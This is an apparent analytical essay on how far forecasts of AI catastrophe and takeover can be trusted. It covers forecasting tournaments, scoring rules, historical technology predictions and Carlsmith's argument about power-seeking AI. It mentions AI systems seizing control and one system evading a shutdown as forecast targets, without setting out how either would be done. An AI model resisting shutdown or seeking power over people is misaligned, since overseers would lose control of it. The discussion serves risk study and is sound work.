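Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate online teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged teams of the two kinds, and everyone argued and forecast again. Finally, each merged team read another team's arguments and could revise once more. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

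Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts. In the table, "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. "Experts" means only the AI experts, about 30 people.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
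| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Someone who trusts tournament records above all else would use the superforecasters' figure.

One reason for caution is that forecasters with outstanding records disagree. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small team that had done extremely well in public forecasting competitions, gave a median probability of 25% that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe of another kind. That is about twelve times the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a takeover need not kill 10% of humanity. But definitions seem unlikely to explain all of it, and the two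 groups' records cannot settle the remaining disagreement.

The expert figure has its own weaknesses. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. By one reader's count, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were probably more worried about AI than experts in general.

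### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The Institute could not pay participants for accuracy about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which paid them for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk. The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people).

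The superforecasters' advantage in predicting other people's forecasts came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. This advantage would favour the lower estimates if skill at predicting forecasts went with skill at predicting the world. Hadshar cites evidence that the two go together over short periods but finds it unclear whether they do over long ones. A judge should not treat the advantage as an error rate, just as a judge should not treat agreement among fingerprint examiners as proof that the prints match.

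Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, did not materially change either side's views. (A later study that paired worried and sceptical forecasters also left them far apart.) The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

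That explanation is plausible, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics' forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked before then either.

### Thirty-eight answers

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

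Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
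| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Each result favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one result alone. The combined ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

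Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. So assuming that technology moves faster than they expect would not correct all their forecasts.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would give AI takeover a probability of zero every year until it happened. A forecaster could therefore have a good record on such questions and still miss an AI takeover.

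The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

The test could have missed a modest correlation, because scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. Still, the researchers built the tournament partly to find such a link, and they have not found one in either direction. On this evidence, neither side in a case could use its expert's short-run accuracy to support a forecast, whether that forecast is 10% or 0.4%.

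### The record since then

The Institute now runs a larger exercise, a monthly survey that it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It asks the same questions of computer scientists, economists and other experts, superforecasters, and members of the public. The few results so far mostly repeat the 2022 pattern.

In late 2025 the panel forecast how AI systems would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the apparent error of four or five years was a difference of about three correct answers, five instead of the two forecast for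 2026. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours, compared with an actual figure of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

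The same survey shows people learning from such surprises. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's importance. Both groups raised their estimates, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. The panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so nobody will be able to score those forecasts soon.

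People who worry about AI do not have a clearly better record of forecasting it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right for two tests of AI ability, too low for two others and somewhat too high for a fifth. The group expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines able to do all human work by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

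A forecaster's record can still help correct one input to a forecast, even if it can't show whose forecast to believe. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% when asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Their record suggests they expected AI to advance too slowly, so by their own reasoning their 0.225% estimate should probably rise, perhaps as far as 1%. The experts' median, on the same assumption about AGI, was 6%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

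### From months to decades

No one has yet scored superforecasters on a question that took decades to resolve. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and its later ones in 2050. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run questions that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

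In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the forecasts reached further ahead.

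This result is more hopeful than Tetlock's remark about five years, since it shows that knowledge can help over decades. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, which are easier to forecast far ahead. Nuclear proliferation also had a history by 1988, when several countries had already acquired the bomb and others had tried and given up. AI takeover may be more like the border question than like proliferation, or unlike either, and the two results from 1988 and 1997 are too few to show which. Technology forecasts from the 1960s and later provide more long-run cases, but they seldom include probabilities.

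### From common events to rare ones

For rare events, simple arithmetic shows how long a record has to be. Suppose Ben gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated events, and Ann suspects that such events really happen 3% of the time. She wants a test that wrongly accuses Ben only 5% of the time if he is right, and catches him 80% of the time if the true rate is 3%. The standard formula for the number of resolved questions gives

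$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97}}{0.03 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 236$$

With 236 questions, Ann should expect two or three events if Ben is right and about seven if she is right. If she also wanted to detect a true rate below 1%, she would need about 287 questions. The questions have to be independent, but questions about AI mostly aren't, because one breakthrough can settle dozens of them in the same direction.

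If none of the events happens, Ann can still put an upper limit on the rate. The chance of seeing no events in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true rate. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ann would need about 790 questions to rule out rates above 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100, and about three million to rule out rates above 0.0001%, their figure for extinction by 2030.

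The Brier score is also a bad tool for finding this kind of mistake. When the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$, so the penalty for a mistaken forecast is the square of its distance from the true chance. If Ben says 0.4% and the truth is 3%, his forecast is too low by a factor of more than seven, but the penalty is only 0.000676. Someone who says 50% about events that happen 40% of the time gets a penalty of 0.01, about fifteen times as large, for a mistake that would seldom matter to anyone preparing for a disaster. A forecaster could therefore understate the chance of every rare catastrophe and still win a tournament scored this way.

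Ben's mistake raises his expected penalty by about 26% under the logarithmic score, compared with 2% under the Brier score. Organisers who want to test forecasts of rare events should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

There are also signs that people are bad at giving small probabilities. One reader of the Institute's 2022 report noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An Institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities or to the subject. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of 1,000. A judge could reasonably ask whether an expert reached the same figure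 in both formats.

### Cooke's test questions

In the 1980s and 1990s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure experts' error rates within the study that uses their judgement. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten to twenty test questions from the same field. The organisers know those answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below them 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

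The expert's calibration score comes from comparing the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, $s_j$, with the shares that should have, $p_j$, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The test statistic for $N$ questions is

$$2N\sum_j s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}$$

and the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are ten test questions. One expert's ranges contain nine of the answers, five in the lower half and four in the upper, with one answer above the range. This expert scores about 0.68. Another's ranges contain only five, with three answers below and two above, and that expert scores about 0.014.

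Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could capture every answer by giving absurdly wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the example, if both experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would count almost fifty times as much as the second.

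Researchers have used the method for nuclear reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, weighting by performance beat equal weights in 32 of the 33. That comparison favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then won in 26 of the 33, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weights.

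This is better evidence than most expert witnesses could offer. It resembles the black-box studies that PCAST wanted for fingerprints, because experts are tested on questions whose answers someone else knows. But Colson and Cooke could only compare experts' performance on some test questions with their performance on others, because the questions that the studies needed experts for usually had no known answers.

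Nobody appears to have published a study of AI takeover that uses Cooke's method. The test questions would be easy enough to write, for example on next year's benchmark scores, company revenue or the number of security incidents. But experts in these studies estimate quantities that someone could measure, and no one will ever measure a probability of takeover. Weighting by accuracy might also change little. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy hardly correlated with long-run risk estimates, so giving more weight to the accurate participants would probably have barely changed the medians. Cooke's method looks more useful for the measurable inputs to a takeover forecast, such as how fast AI systems will improve.

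### Automated forecasters

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions, which removes one practical limit on the size of a forecaster's record. A person might answer a few hundred questions in a year, but a program can answer thousands. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually generates new questions and scores AI systems and people as the outcomes become known.

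In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies building such systems, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that parity means the two are statistically indistinguishable. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal competition, for the first time.

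Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals won by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by only 0.26 in summer 2026. The last margin is far too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. So the record of "AI forecasters" depends heavily on which ones a person picks, and picking the best after the results are in makes them look better than they are.

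The parity claim is also open to doubt. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is easy to check. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price before answering. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore reach parity on these questions largely by copying the price, but for forecasts about 2100 there is no market price that a system should copy.

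Automated forecasters make it much easier to check forecasts of rare events. A program could give probabilities for 1,000 unrelated events that each seem to have about a 1% chance, and within a year its developers could easily tell whether the true rate was 1% or 3%. They could also keep the program unchanged, which is impossible with a human expert. That would ease the generality problem, because there would be no dispute over which method produced the forecast. The record would apply only to that version, though, and companies replace their systems every few months.

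Forecasting programs do less to solve the problem of long-range forecasts. Developers can test a program on old questions using only information from before the answers were known, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks in, and it warns against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy that depend on such tests. Somebody could in principle train a system only on text written before 1950 and score its forecasts for 2000. That would be the first large test of fifty-year forecasts, if enough old text exists to train a capable system and no later information gets in. But it would only test forecasts about the twentieth century, when no technology took control from people.

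Takeover forecasts also depend on conditional questions, such as how likely AI systems are to seize control if companies build AGI by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers were working on a better test and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

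A forecasting program with a measured record would help most with questions about AI that resolve within months, such as whether a company will report that its system evaded a shutdown or whether a regulator will halt a training run. A judge could admit those forecasts on much the same basis as a fingerprint comparison, with an error rate taken from thousands of similar questions. Using them to estimate the probability of an AI takeover would also require showing which of these events are steps toward a takeover and how often one leads to the next.

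## How often have predictions about technology been wrong?

Unlike forecasting tournaments, old predictions about technology include hundreds of forecasts that looked a decade or more ahead and whose dates have passed. Researchers who checked them report error rates from 24% to 86%. Some of that spread comes from differences between technologies, but much of it comes from how the researchers chose the predictions and what they counted as right.

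### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (remarkable and came true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (seemed absurd). About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

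The best-rated predictions included the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, but no more than about half in any other field. According to Albright, the difference arose because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

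Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant more than that most of the predictions had a good chance, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, at odds from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour. Odds of 5 to 1 in favour are a probability of 83%, so each prediction on the main list should have been more likely than that. Forecasters that confident should have got more than 83 of the 100 right, and Kahn and Wiener got about 45.

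### Right about the event, wrong about the date

Kahn and Wiener's predictions only had to come true by 2000. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm later renamed Bryce, set a stricter test when it checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

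In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point, but forecasters who used numerical data predicted the timing better.

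Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on subjects including technology, population and the economy. Mullins's team could check 435 of them, and 152 (35%) had succeeded. The rate for technology was 37%. Accuracy did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

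These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier 14%. The 30% rule favours long forecasts, because a 33-year forecast can miss by ten years and still count as correct, while a ten-year forecast can miss by only three, but both studies used it. Open Philanthropy chose its documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have made their forecasts more accurate. The 14% might therefore reflect the documents in the earlier study more than long-range forecasting in general.

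Mullins also found large differences between methods. Forecasters who extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and groups of experts 16%. The result for experts is weaker evidence against using expert surveys to date advanced AI than it seems, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, and some of those predicted things that already existed. One was that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

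### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy of these studies. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020, from works of the 1990s that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

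The test was fairly lenient. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had demonstrated a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if few people had it. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions that were too vague to assess. But they removed the forecasters' qualifiers, turning "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available", which probably lowered the forecasters' scores. Some forecasters also contradicted each other, with one saying that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons and others saying that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft.

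Looser measures gave higher scores. About 81% of the predictions were at least half right, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had made progress and still attracted investment. The 89% figure is hardly an accuracy rate, because Kahn and Wiener's prediction of human hibernation would meet the same standard if enough laboratories were making progress on it.

Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They call this a more profound limitation than the others, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. All of these studies start from predictions that somebody made, so they can measure false alarms but not how often a technology arrived that nobody had predicted.

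### Three science fiction writers

Futurists are often famous because a few of their predictions came true, which makes them a poor sample. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had made many predictions about technology but were known mainly for their fiction. (Clarke is a doubtful case, since his reputation owes something to his early proposal for communications satellites.)

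In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) assesses the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's came true, as did about a third of Heinlein's. Leech concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
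|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 33 years ahead | Happened by 2000, in the judges' average opinion | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those over ten years, from about 300 | Happened within 30% of the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, for ten years or more ahead | The same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 20 to 30 years ahead | A working system exists by 2020 | 76% |
| Leech | Nonfiction by three writers | Came true, with ambiguous ones left out | About a third to a half |

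Different timing rules account for part of the disagreement. Mullins's team also checked *The Year 2000* and found that 12 of 32 predictions succeeded, or 37.5%, compared with Albright's 45%. They included predictions from outside the book's famous list, such as figures for population and electricity. They also applied the 30% rule, under which a prediction made in 1967 for 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between about 1990 and 2010. Taken strictly, this means an invention that arrived in 1975 would count as a success under Albright's rule but not under Mullins's. Albright's rule better suits a forecast of AI takeover by 2100, since a takeover in 2040 would hardly show that the forecaster was wrong.

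Who judges the predictions can matter even more. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting rapid progress in AI, claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong, according to the futurist blog Andy Hinesight. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and accuses him of stretching the facts in his own favour. Kurzweil and Luu may not have scored the same predictions, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

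The researchers also left out many predictions they could not check. Mullins's team verified only 435 of the 761 forecasts that seemed specific enough. The success rate would be 20% if all the others were wrong and 63% if all were right. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a larger version of the defence study began with 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055.

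Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, shows that even a prediction that sounds specific can be hard to judge. In 1964, experts expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to arrive between 1971 and 1991. If this means something like the internet, the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

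Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much of value from the historical record. Nobody knows how hard the predictions were, because there is rarely a simple rule or a poll from the time to compare them with. A forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting only that the world's population will stay above five billion. Mullins and Fye et al. compared forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by how they modelled the guesses. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody had planned to check their work.

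The studies used different methods, so a lawyer cannot simply ask an expert for the error rate of technology predictions. Despite these differences, predictions about computing did better than others in the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it, and specific expertise made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Accuracy also varied by field, from 18% for housing to 78% for the most accurate field, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. A forecast of AI takeover is mostly about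 effects, so it belongs to the less accurate group.

### Predictions about AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it about 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong.

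Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, found in 2016 that this conclusion rested on a misread column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake. Because of it, their study can't show whether expertise helps.

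Predictions about narrower tasks have done better. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers' median dates included 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing high-school essays, and language models could plausibly do both by then. Patrick Levermore counted the narrow-task milestones reached by early 2023 and found ten, where the researchers had expected nine.

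The Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the score from always saying 50%. Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too hopeful overall. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put every one correspondingly closer. So as of 2023 they were not clearly biased in either direction.

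Despite that balance, some forecasts for particular tasks were far off. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In December 2025 a system built by the start-up Axiom solved all twelve of that year's problems, although it finished some after the time limit. The researchers had also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, which did not happen. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

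The researchers' median date for human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, also moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That shift may well be a sensible response to new evidence, but at least one of the two dates must be wrong by six years or more. The answers depend on how the question is worded, too.

The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own twelve-month forecasts in *Predictions*, which lists nine from the 2026 edition that are still open. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, although the prediction has since come true. The team defends the strict grading on the grounds that a forecast has to be able to fail by its deadline. That is reasonable for someone who needs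 to know what will happen next year, but someone preparing for a catastrophe would care much less whether a warning was two years early.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Predictions of progress and warnings of disaster have different records. Enthusiasm can lead people to predict progress too soon, while a warning may lead people to prevent the disaster.

The best-known count of false alarms is favourable to those who warn. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency. They looked for cases where a government had regulated something as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. They found only four:

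- the American swine flu scare of 1976
- the sweetener saccharin
- food irradiation
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

In most of the other cases the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had acted on the warning. The mistakes could be harmful. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in 1976, but the pandemic never came, and some people developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine.

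Somebody had already called each of the 88 warnings a false alarm, and that accusation held up in four cases, or about 5%. This is not the error rate of warnings in general, because a full list would also include many warnings that nobody ever disputed and many groundless ones that everyone ignored. Hansen and Tickner did not count a warning as false if no government had acted on it or if the evidence was still unsettled. Nearly all of their cases also concerned hazards that scientists could study in animals, patients or fields.

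David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. About two in five of the 79 did not mention uncertainty. The people who made the failed predictions were right that climate change is dangerous, but wrong about the size or date of the danger. The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a similar error in 1968, when he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

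We can't tell from either count how often warnings are false, because each depends on how the researchers selected cases. Hansen and Tickner started with warnings that had been called false alarms and excluded those that didn't meet a strict definition. Rode and Fischbeck started with the most extreme predictions, so their count leaves out every warning of a smaller harm that did occur.

### One forecast in three reference classes

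Suppose Ann tells a court that there is a 10% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and a lawyer asks how often predictions like hers have been wrong. The answer depends on the reference class, as did the estimate of how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled.

| Reference class | Record | Share wrong | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of human-level AI | Armstrong and Sotala's collection, dates up to 2012 | 100% | 0% |
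| Expert warnings about a technology | Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms | 5% | Up to 95% |
| Predictions of human extinction | Every one whose date has passed | 100% | 0% |

Ann's opponents would choose the first or the third class, and her own side would choose the second. None of the classes supports a figure near 10%. If the court accepted these rates without adjustment, it would have to conclude that a takeover was either impossible or almost certain.

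Past AI predictions mostly show that people expect human-level AI too soon. Simon's error about 1985 doesn't show that machines will never be able to do every kind of work a person can. The record gives Ann a reason to predict a later date for any takeover, which matters less for a deadline in 2100 than for one in 2030. Her opponents also got a 100% error rate only by choosing a narrow class of predictions. With Albright's predictions about computers and communication, the rate would have been about 20%.

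The 95% is too high for the reasons that limit Hansen and Tickner's study, and because many of the harms in the study were already happening when scientists warned about them, whereas nobody has yet seen even a small AI takeover. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, considers another reference class that Ann's opponents might prefer, the deaths AI has caused so far. Extrapolating from those deaths to extinction would probably give a very low probability, but it would describe current AI, not the systems people are worried about.

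A high error rate alone doesn't count against Ann, because most warnings given a 10% chance should be false alarms. The number of warnings matters more. If 48 unrelated disasters each had a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be about 0.6%. The 48 failed predictions that Rode and Fischbeck counted would be strong evidence against anyone who had given each of them 10% if the predictions had been independent, but they weren't, because they were all about the same climate.

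However many predictions of extinction have failed, their error rate can't show how likely such predictions are to come true, because only survivors can check the record. Suppose experts on each of 1,000 planets like Earth make ten predictions of extinction, each with a 10% chance of coming true. About 349 of the planets survive, and researchers on every one of them find that all ten predictions failed. Now suppose experts on 1,000 safer planets also make ten predictions each, but each prediction has only a one in a million chance of coming true. Nearly all of these planets survive. Researchers in both groups would report an error rate of 100%, although the predictions on the dangerous planets were 100,000 times more likely to come true.

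About 1,000 safe planets and 349 dangerous ones survive, so a researcher who did not know which kind they were on might conclude, from being alive, that their planet has about a 74% chance of being safe. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that a record kept by survivors will understate such risks, and Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that it need not. If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is some evidence that the risk of extinction has been low. That evidence would be just as strong if nobody had ever predicted the end of the world, because it comes from survival and not from the failed predictions.

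## Can the error rates of the methods behind a forecast be combined?

An expert who builds a forecast from several methods, each supplying one input, can calculate an error for the whole forecast. The arithmetic is simple, but the expert has to know the size of each method's error and how strongly the errors are correlated. In forecasts of AI takeover, researchers can measure the errors in one or two inputs, such as how fast AI systems are improving. Nobody has measured the errors in the other inputs, which include those people disagree about most.

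### An argument in six premises

The best-known forecast of this kind is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith argues from six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

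Open Philanthropy asked others to review the argument. In 2023, Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median answers.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Twelve reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
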